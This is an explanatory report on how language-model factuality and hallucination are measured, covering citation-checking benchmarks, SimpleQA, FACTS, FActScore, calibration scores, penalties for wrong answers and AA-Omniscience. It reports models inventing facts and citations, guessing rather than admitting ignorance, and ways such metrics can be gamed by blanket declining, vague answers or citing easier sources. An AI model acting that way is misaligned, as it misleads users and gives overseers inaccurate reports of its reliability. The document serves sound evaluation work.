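A model grader extracts claims that have a citation and searches the web for each source, reading the full text where it can, including PDFs. The reference check fails if the source doesn't exist or if any detail of the citation, such as the year or page, is wrong. The content check fails if the source doesn't fully support the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA, OpenAI's factual quiz, for the claim that it covers "time-sensitive knowledge". This passed the reference check but failed the content check, because SimpleQA's questions were meant to have answers that don't change over time.

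Programming needed different rules because people rarely cite sources for code. The grader looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds one. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 with web search hallucinated in about 30% of cases. That figure is the unweighted average of the rates for four fields, and a "case" is an entire response in programming but a single claim in the other three.

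| Model | Average | Programming | Law | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

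These were the best and worst results only among models released between August and December 2025. Search helped a great deal with research and medicine. But with search, GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly in law, and Opus did slightly worse at programming.

The rates are best read as a measure of how often a reader who followed a citation would not find what the model described. Opus's rate of 84% doesn't mean that 84% of what it wrote about research was false, because a true claim also fails if the model attaches it to the wrong paper, gets the year wrong or cites a source that supports only part of it. Without search, the model also had to produce exact citations from memory, which is difficult.

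Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately for research questions. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that correctly cited a real source but went beyond its content.

| Model | Reference failed | Content failed | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
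| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

Search nearly eliminated bad references for both models. For GPT-5.2, however, the share of claims whose reference was correct but didn't support them barely changed. These errors are harder for a user to catch, because a quick check will confirm that the paper exists. Opus's share halved, but this may not be because it read more carefully. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. A model can apparently do better on this test by citing easier sources, which may not be what a researcher wants.

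These figures have several limits. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three fields with citations, and checked at most five claims per response. That gives up to 1,500 claims per model and field, but claims from the same conversation tend to pass or fail together, so the margin of error is wider than it would be for 1,500 independent claims. The grader is given about 1,500 words of the most relevant text for each claim, which may not be enough when a claim draws on distant parts of a paper. In a check of just over 120 claims, the grader agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content judgments. The figures also exclude claims without a citation.

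In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and they found that GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references later in the conversation. Opus repeated only 10 of 256, so repetition can't be the main cause for every model. The follow-up questions may simply be harder, since the instructions for writing them asked for specific questions. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation as requests changed from broad ones to build something to narrow ones about a single function.

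More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with reasoning switched off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus's rate fell only slightly from low effort to high, staying at about 45%, but its answers contained more claims to check (1,454 instead of 1,184), so the number of unsupported claims rose from about 547 to 651.

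## Factuality about the world

A summary can pass a consistency check even if it repeats a misprinted dose from its source. To score factuality, an evaluator first has to establish what is true of the world.

Facts change, and reputable sources conflict. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both. The identity of Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* depends on the season, and history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Other claims have no settled answer. For example, the search chatbot PerplexityAI wrote that an actress had appeared in several "successful films". A checker could object that one of them lost money, but critics might still have loved it.

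*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of a model's output is supported by a source that readers trust, such as Wikipedia, instead of measuring truth directly. This resembles a consistency check, except that the model doesn't receive the source and the evaluator vouches for its accuracy. Errors in the source therefore make the score wrong too.

### SimpleQA and its three grades

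Wei and colleagues at OpenAI avoided most of these problems in SimpleQA by using only questions with one short answer that should never change. One annotator wrote each question and answer and linked to a page that supported the answer. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

A model grader compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a response that names both men, even if it hedges. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does advice to look it up online. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on only two.

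An F-score combines the grades by taking the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted only 65% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, or 28.9% of all questions, so its F-score was 35.0. GPT-4o attempted almost every question, got 38.2% of all questions right and had an F-score of 38.4.

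These scores are low partly by design. Models had already mastered older quizzes such as TriviaQA, so Wei and colleagues wanted questions that would still separate good models from better ones. Annotators saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, as they wrote each question, and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. GPT-4o's 38.2% therefore does not estimate how often it answered ordinary questions correctly. Claude's low scores suggest that the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's models.

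Choosing questions that models get wrong also tends to collect faulty questions, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the final questions, then examined the disagreements by hand. They estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. One was about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at a Canadian exhibition, but the car was shown there in both 2014 and 2015.

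### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000. Most of the questions they removed were not wrong.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Same source page as another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Very similar to another question | 431 | 2,664 |
| Source's publisher restricts use by AI companies | 809 | 1,855 |
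| Too many questions with one topic or type of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous question or conflicting sources | 145 | 1,073 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 | 1,000 |

Repetition was a serious problem in the original set. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that answered them all correctly gained almost three percentage points. Dates made up 32.8% of the original answers and, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, make up 22% of the new ones.

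The 145 questions with ambiguities or conflicts were about 12% of those left at that stage, four times the fault rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures are compatible because Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and faulty questions were probably overrepresented among these.

They also changed how the grader treats numbers. The reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and the old grader marked 8,333 as incorrect. The new reference answer allows any number from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts, such as the number of games a player appeared in, still need an exact match.

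Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F-score of 55.1 on the original set. Its score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as Haas and colleagues removed conflicts and added these ranges, then fell to 55.6 when they dropped the easiest questions, so the repairs and the added difficulty nearly cancelled out. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, which isn't surprising because it was one of three models whose failures had guided the selection.

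### Scores with and without search

Without search, these tests measure what a model can recall from training. In September 2025 Haas and colleagues reported F-scores of 55.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52.3 for GPT-5 and 28.3 for Claude Opus 4, which declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. With tools such as search, performance was "near perfect". Haas and colleagues advise against using the benchmark with such tools, because the model then only needs to find and read the right page.

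Recall has improved since then. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a collection of second-hand benchmark results, lists February 2026 scores on the original questions of 74.0% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. These are probably scores without search, because the list's 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is close to what Haas and colleagues measured without tools.

A product with built-in search can score well below "near perfect". The start-up Oumi, working for the *New York Times*, ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Google Search and checked the AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above the links. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

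Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links therefore fell from about 54% to 40%, even though more answers were correct. Sometimes the system found the right page and misread it. For example, it found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but reported no record of his induction.

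Google rightly objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder extrapolates from the 9% error rate to millions of wrong answers an hour, but this assumes ordinary searches are as hard as questions chosen because a model had failed them. Oumi also checked the answers with its own model, which can make mistakes. These problems don't explain the decline in support from the linked pages, unless the checker treated the two rounds differently.

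According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company, has a newer test called AA-Omniscience that combines recall and a model's tendency to invent an answer when it doesn't know one in a single score. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1 with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The score isn't a percentage of correct answers, so it can't be compared with a SimpleQA score.

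### The FACTS suite

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's FACTS suite, which combines four tests. One is FACTS Grounding, whose second version reuses the prompts of the first with new graders. The others test answers about images, recall from memory and the use of a search engine. The overall score is the plain average of the four. Most of the percentages below have a margin of error of about two points, or three to four for images.

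| Model | Average | Document | Image | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 62.4 |

Models with similar average scores can differ on individual tests in ways that matter to a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have about the same overall score, but GPT-5 scores about 14 points higher with a search engine and 7 points lower from memory. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.1 scored below GPT-5 on all four tests, though the gap on images is within the margin of error.

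Subtracting the memory score from the search score, which gives 43 points for Claude Opus 4.5, does not isolate the benefit of searching, because the two tests use different questions. The 2,104 memory questions reflect what many users want to know and have answers in Wikipedia, but none of the five openly available models that Cheng and colleagues tried could answer any of them. Many of the 1,884 search questions require several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Cheng and colleagues removed any search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

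Human raters checked the answers in both sets. For the memory test they rejected disputed facts, and for the search test they kept only answers that seemed unlikely to change within five years. This makes the scoring more reliable, but a high score is little evidence that a model can correctly answer questions such as who currently runs a company.

Cheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the memory test's reference answers and to grade the responses, which might favour Google's models. However, people verified the reference answers, and a panel of graders from Google, OpenAI and xAI produced the same ranking.

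To pass the image test, a response must include the essential facts on a list written by people and must not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong position and colour for the artist's signature. A model that says more has more chances to cover the essential facts, but also more chances to make a mistake. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68.4% against 59.9%) but avoided contradictions less often (57.3% against 64.7%).

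### Scoring long answers claim by claim

This trade-off is central to scoring long answers, which may contain dozens of claims. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Marking whole sentences right or wrong would hide which facts were supported.

FActScore instead splits the text into single claims, or atomic facts, as an entailment check does, and checks each one against Wikipedia. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes" contains three claims. Wikipedia supports the place and the year but not the number of prizes, since she won two, so the response scores 2/3. A model's score is the average over the responses in which it gave an answer.

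Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to split the biographies into individual claims and check them. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, despite its search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the method, usually with a language model to split and check the text.

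A claim marked "unsupported" is not always false. Of 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI that Min and colleagues examined, seven were about things Wikipedia did not mention, such as an actor's donations to charity. Annotators had marked another three as unsupported by mistake.

Wikipedia works well for checking biographies but covers many other subjects thinly. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses web search instead. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE uses a language model to split a response into individual facts, write search queries for each one, and judge from the results whether the fact has support. The Google DeepMind researchers also released LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long answers on 38 topics.

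*MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with paid crowdworkers on 72% of claims and was right in 76 of 100 disagreements sampled at random. If that sample was typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all claims (24% of the 28% in dispute), plus any on which SAFE and the crowdworkers made the same mistake.

### Why precision needs a target

The share of claims with support is a form of precision and, like the precision in BLEU, rewards saying little. A biography that gives only a famous person's nationality and profession would probably score 100%. The SAFE researchers therefore added a form of recall based on K, the number of supported facts that a user is assumed to want. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the calculation for a response with S supported and N unsupported facts:

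precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a response makes 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and the target is 40. Precision is 16/20, or 0.8, and recall is 16/40, or 0.4. F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.53. The table compares this response with a very short one and a long one, and shows the effect of lowering the target to 16.

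| Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 40 | F1 at 40 | F1 at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The two-claim response scores highest on precision alone. The longest response scores highest with a target of 40, even though 18 of its claims lack support, and the middle one scores highest with a target of 16. The choice of target can therefore change which model ranks first.

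There is no obviously right way to set the target number of claims. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that evaluators have used the median number of claims that a group of models produces, so the standard for a complete answer depends on the models under test. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls such a target "semi-arbitrary" and reports the number of supported claims instead. Counting supported claims also ignores their importance, so a biography of Nixon could reach the target with details of his naval career and never mention Watergate.

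Jafari and colleagues list the facts a good answer should include by extracting them from retrieved documents about the question. A language model rates each fact for relevance and importance. Recall is the share of these facts that the response covers, optionally weighted by the ratings. They conclude that models do better on precision than on recall. This holds for biographies, where GPT-4o mini had a precision of 13.3% and a recall of 9.1%, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

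The 13.3% precision that Jafari and colleagues measured is far below the 58.3% that Min and colleagues found for the much older ChatGPT. The most likely reason is that the two studies checked claims against different evidence. Jafari and colleagues compared each claim with a limited set of retrieved passages, which supplied an average of only 11.4 reference facts per biography, and most claims were "not supported" rather than contradicted. A precision score therefore means little unless the evaluators describe the evidence they used.

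### The same facts, alone and in a longer answer

Scoring long answers is slow and depends on many choices, so it would be convenient if a short quiz could replace it. Wei and colleagues left open whether it can. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. Their benchmark, SLAQ, has five factual questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half from widely read pages and half from obscure ones. Every model answered the five questions one at a time and also answered one longer query asking for all five facts.

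Almost all of the 16 models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately than in one longer answer. In the longer answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The chance of getting the next fact right was 57% after four correct facts and 24% after three wrong ones.

These figures do not prove that length itself causes the errors. The language model that wrote the questions may have started with well-known facts and moved on to obscure ones, so the fifth fact would be harder in any format. Shuffling the questions would help separate the two explanations. The runs could also arise because some topics are easier than others, since a model that knows a famous subject will tend to get all five facts right. Min and colleagues saw a similar decline towards the end of biographies. They too suggested that early facts, such as nationality,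 appear more often in training data, and they also suggested that early errors lead to later ones.

The comparison between formats avoids this problem because it uses the same facts. Nearly every model was either right in both formats or wrong in both on 73% to 78% of facts. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, since a model that was right 45% of the time in short answers and 40% in long ones would match on 51% of facts even if the results were unrelated. Short answers therefore help predict whether long ones will be right, but the two results differ for about a quarter of facts. Most of the agreement came from facts that the models got wrong both times.

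All 16 models were small, with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the gap may be narrower in leading systems. Even so, a SimpleQA score doesn't measure the share of true claims in a report by the same model. SimpleQA doesn't test which facts a model includes, and a model that gives the correct date when asked directly may still get it wrong in the fourth paragraph of a report. Anyone who wants a model to write briefings therefore needs to check the briefings it produces, including their later pages.

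## Calibration and admitting ignorance

When a model is likely to get a date wrong, it can avoid misleading the reader by expressing uncertainty or leaving the date out. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the tendency to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Abstention is declining to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". A model can be good at any one of these and bad at the others.

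### Scoring confidence

Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions, get 60 right and attach a confidence to every answer.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 99% on 60, 90% on 40 | 60 and 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| C | 90% on 50, 30% on 50 | 45 and 15 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

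To compute expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. For model B, the error is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90, or about 0.37. The discrimination column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

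The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Model A's score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Lower scores are better, and the score improves with both calibration and discrimination.

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Model B's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but anyone who takes its 90% literally will be misled 40 times. If each model answered only when its confidence was at least 75%, A would answer no questions, B would answer all 100 and get 40 wrong, and C would answer 50 and get five wrong. But a model doesn't have to act on its confidence, and C could still answer all 100.

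### Confidence in reasoning models

A low calibration error can hide large faults, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The paper used a separate predictor to estimate the chance that each answer was right, and corrected its estimates topic by topic. After this correction, for computer-security questions on which the predictor was 70% to 80% confident, its confidence averaged 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were right.

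They then divided these answers by whether the model had considered several plausible answers in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. When it had, only 50.0% of the final answers were right, compared with 90.6% when it had not. The predictor's average confidence was about 76% for both groups.

To correct this, Fedorova and colleagues had a language model check each chain of thought for features such as expressions of uncertainty or changes of mind. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusted the predictor's confidence for the group of answers where it was furthest off, until the remaining errors were small. This cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with correcting by topic alone. The method only needs features of the text to correlate with errors, so it can work even if the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

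This model's reasoning text therefore contains useful information about whether its answer is right. But the confidence came from an outside predictor, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning model's answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. The experiment also covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests do little to reward a model for admitting ignorance, even if it can recognise the limits of its knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at OpenAI, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and argue that both training and testing encourage them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

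Their argument starts with pretraining. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training data. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test the classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove that:

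share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements, and V/E is tiny for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of its training text at the classifier's cutoff, and pretraining tends to make it small. So for arbitrary facts like birthdays, if 20% appear exactly once in the training data, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of all such facts wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

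Later training could fix this by teaching the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading instructions may still favour a passable answer containing invented facts. Under right-or-wrong grading, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. Developers choose and adjust models by these scores, so they end up with models that guess.

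The claim about guessing is certain because it follows from arithmetic. The claim about developers is plausible, but it concerns how companies behave and can't be proved mathematically. Companies also have some reason to reward caution even if benchmarks don't, because their customers complain about invented facts.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

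p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstain when it doesn't. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and an answer held with 60% confidence is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6. Under plain accuracy, the same answer is worth +0.6. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

| Threshold | Penalty | Answer held with 60% confidence | Answer held with 95% confidence |
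|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | +0.50 |

Exams have long penalized wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the SAT. Kalai and colleagues add two conditions for language models. The question should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers, and the rule should apply to the main benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate hallucination test can't outweigh many others that reward guessing.

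*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, calls a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric". It also describes an equivalent rule that is easier to explain, in which a wrong answer loses no points but abstaining earns t points. With t = 0.75, a model should guess only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

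### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem using SimpleQA results from two of the company's models. The first three columns below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right, of those attempted | F-score | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% | 30 | −4 |
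| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% | 24 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the GPT-5 model, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. SimpleQA's F-score ranks the GPT-5 model first, so the problem here is that people report accuracy alone. But the F-score still encourages a good deal of guessing, because a guess raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30 therefore gains on average from any guess more than 15% likely to be right.

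The comparison shows that accuracy alone can hide large differences between models, but not that grading caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. Kalai and colleagues later found that the GPT-5 model was more accurate than o4-mini when the questions stated the scoring rule, which suggests that it had earlier declined to answer some questions it could have answered correctly.

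In another experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and if not, the model abstained. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also reduced accuracy. Accuracy was almost certain to fall, because the procedure can discard right answers but can't add any. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected the procedure despite the drop in wrong answers.

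### Objections

Some critics worry that models could abstain too often. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast quoted by IBM Think that a model that always replied "I don't know" would not be very useful either. The proposed penalty partly addresses this, because a model that abstains loses the points it could have earned on questions it was likely to get right.

Choosing the threshold is harder because no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Inventing an elevator's weight limit is much more dangerous than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the question states it. This makes comparisons between models fair, but a hospital would still want results at a threshold that reflects the harm its own patients could suffer.

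Sorting answers into "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" also leaves out much of what a careful person does. For example, saying that someone born on 30 September was born "sometime in autumn" is vague but useful. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories are incomplete, but defend them as a practical improvement on having only two.

Another criticism concerns the theory's definition of truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the 2025 paper, defined facts as whatever could appear in the source of the training documents. If a model trained on Wikipedia wrote a true sentence that was absent from Wikipedia, the sentence would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper instead starts with statements already divided into valid ones and errors. This avoids that problem, but an evaluator still has to decide which statements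 are valid.

Soule also expects that models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues disagree, and give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". The example proves that hallucination is avoidable in principle, though such a program would be a poor substitute for a general chatbot. Vempala told IBM Think that changing pretraining to treat "I don't know" more leniently could make models worse overall, because researchers don't fully understand why the present method works so well.

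### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes a penalty for wrong answers in a public ranking. The original benchmark had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A model grader marks each response correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if a fuel's heating value is 24.8 and the question asks for one decimal place, "25" is partly correct.

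The main score, called the Omniscience Index or net score, is:

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This can differ greatly from the share of its answers that are wrong. The table shows two imaginary models, each with a rate of 4.2% on 100 questions, assuming no partly correct answers.

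| Right | Not right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 1.7 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 90 | 3.8 | 3.8% | 27% |

In the launch results from November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Haiku's much lower rate still implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions against 16 right ones, compared with about 49 wrong and 39 right for GPT-5. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8.

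### Checking the November 2026 figures

The 4.2% figure comes from a news article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), which describes it as the hallucination rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on factual questions and attributes it to a 7 November update of AA-Omniscience. But at the start of that month, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave Carbon a rate of 11%. It listed 4% for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, so the article may have confused the two. According to the same page, the denominator is still the questions that a model did not answer correctly.

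Carbon had a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. These published figures are enough to estimate the outcomes per 100 questions.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 4 or 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly right | 36 or 37 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

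Fable answered more questions correctly than Carbon but gave about five times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable would come first if the penalty were less than about half a point, while Carbon would win by more than 40 points if it were 3 points. These calculations assume that both models would behave the same way under a different penalty, but they might not if the question stated the penalty.

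Scores have risen quickly. Shortly after launch, Gemini 3 Pro reached 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed its lead mainly to accuracy, with hallucination still high. Carbon's 54 is on version 1.1, which lowered most models' scores by dropping questions that had become too easy. The rise is consistent with developers responding to rankings that penalize mistakes, but models also learned more facts over that year, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the change came from the penalty.

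Artificial Analysis has also added the benchmark to its general ranking of models, much as Kalai and colleagues recommended. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the 3,000 questions of version 1.1 makes up 10% of that ranking, and avoiding hallucinations another 5%.

### When declining everything wins

A penalty for wrong answers can reward a model for not answering. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0 on the Omniscience Index, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models at launch. With a 1-point penalty, it would also have beaten both OpenAI models in the SimpleQA comparison. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but found no model that came close to doing this. Even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest reducing the penalty to half a point. A model that answered everything and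 got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, beating the program that never answered.

The hallucination rate is easier to game, because a model that declines every question gets 0%. In the general ranking, it would get the full 5% for avoiding hallucinations and none of the 10% for accuracy. One list published by Artificial Analysis puts MiniCPM5-1B first, with a rate of 1%. The model is tiny, so it almost certainly achieved that by declining most questions. Vague answers also lower the rate, because a partly correct answer adds to the denominator but doesn't count as a hallucination.

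Evaluators can expose both tricks by publishing the shares of right, partly right, wrong and declined answers together. They can also follow Kalai and colleagues and ask the same questions under several stated penalties for wrong answers, including no penalty. A model that always declines will score zero when it is told to guess, and one that always guesses will lose heavily when the penalty is 9 points.

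## Reasoning judged by final answers

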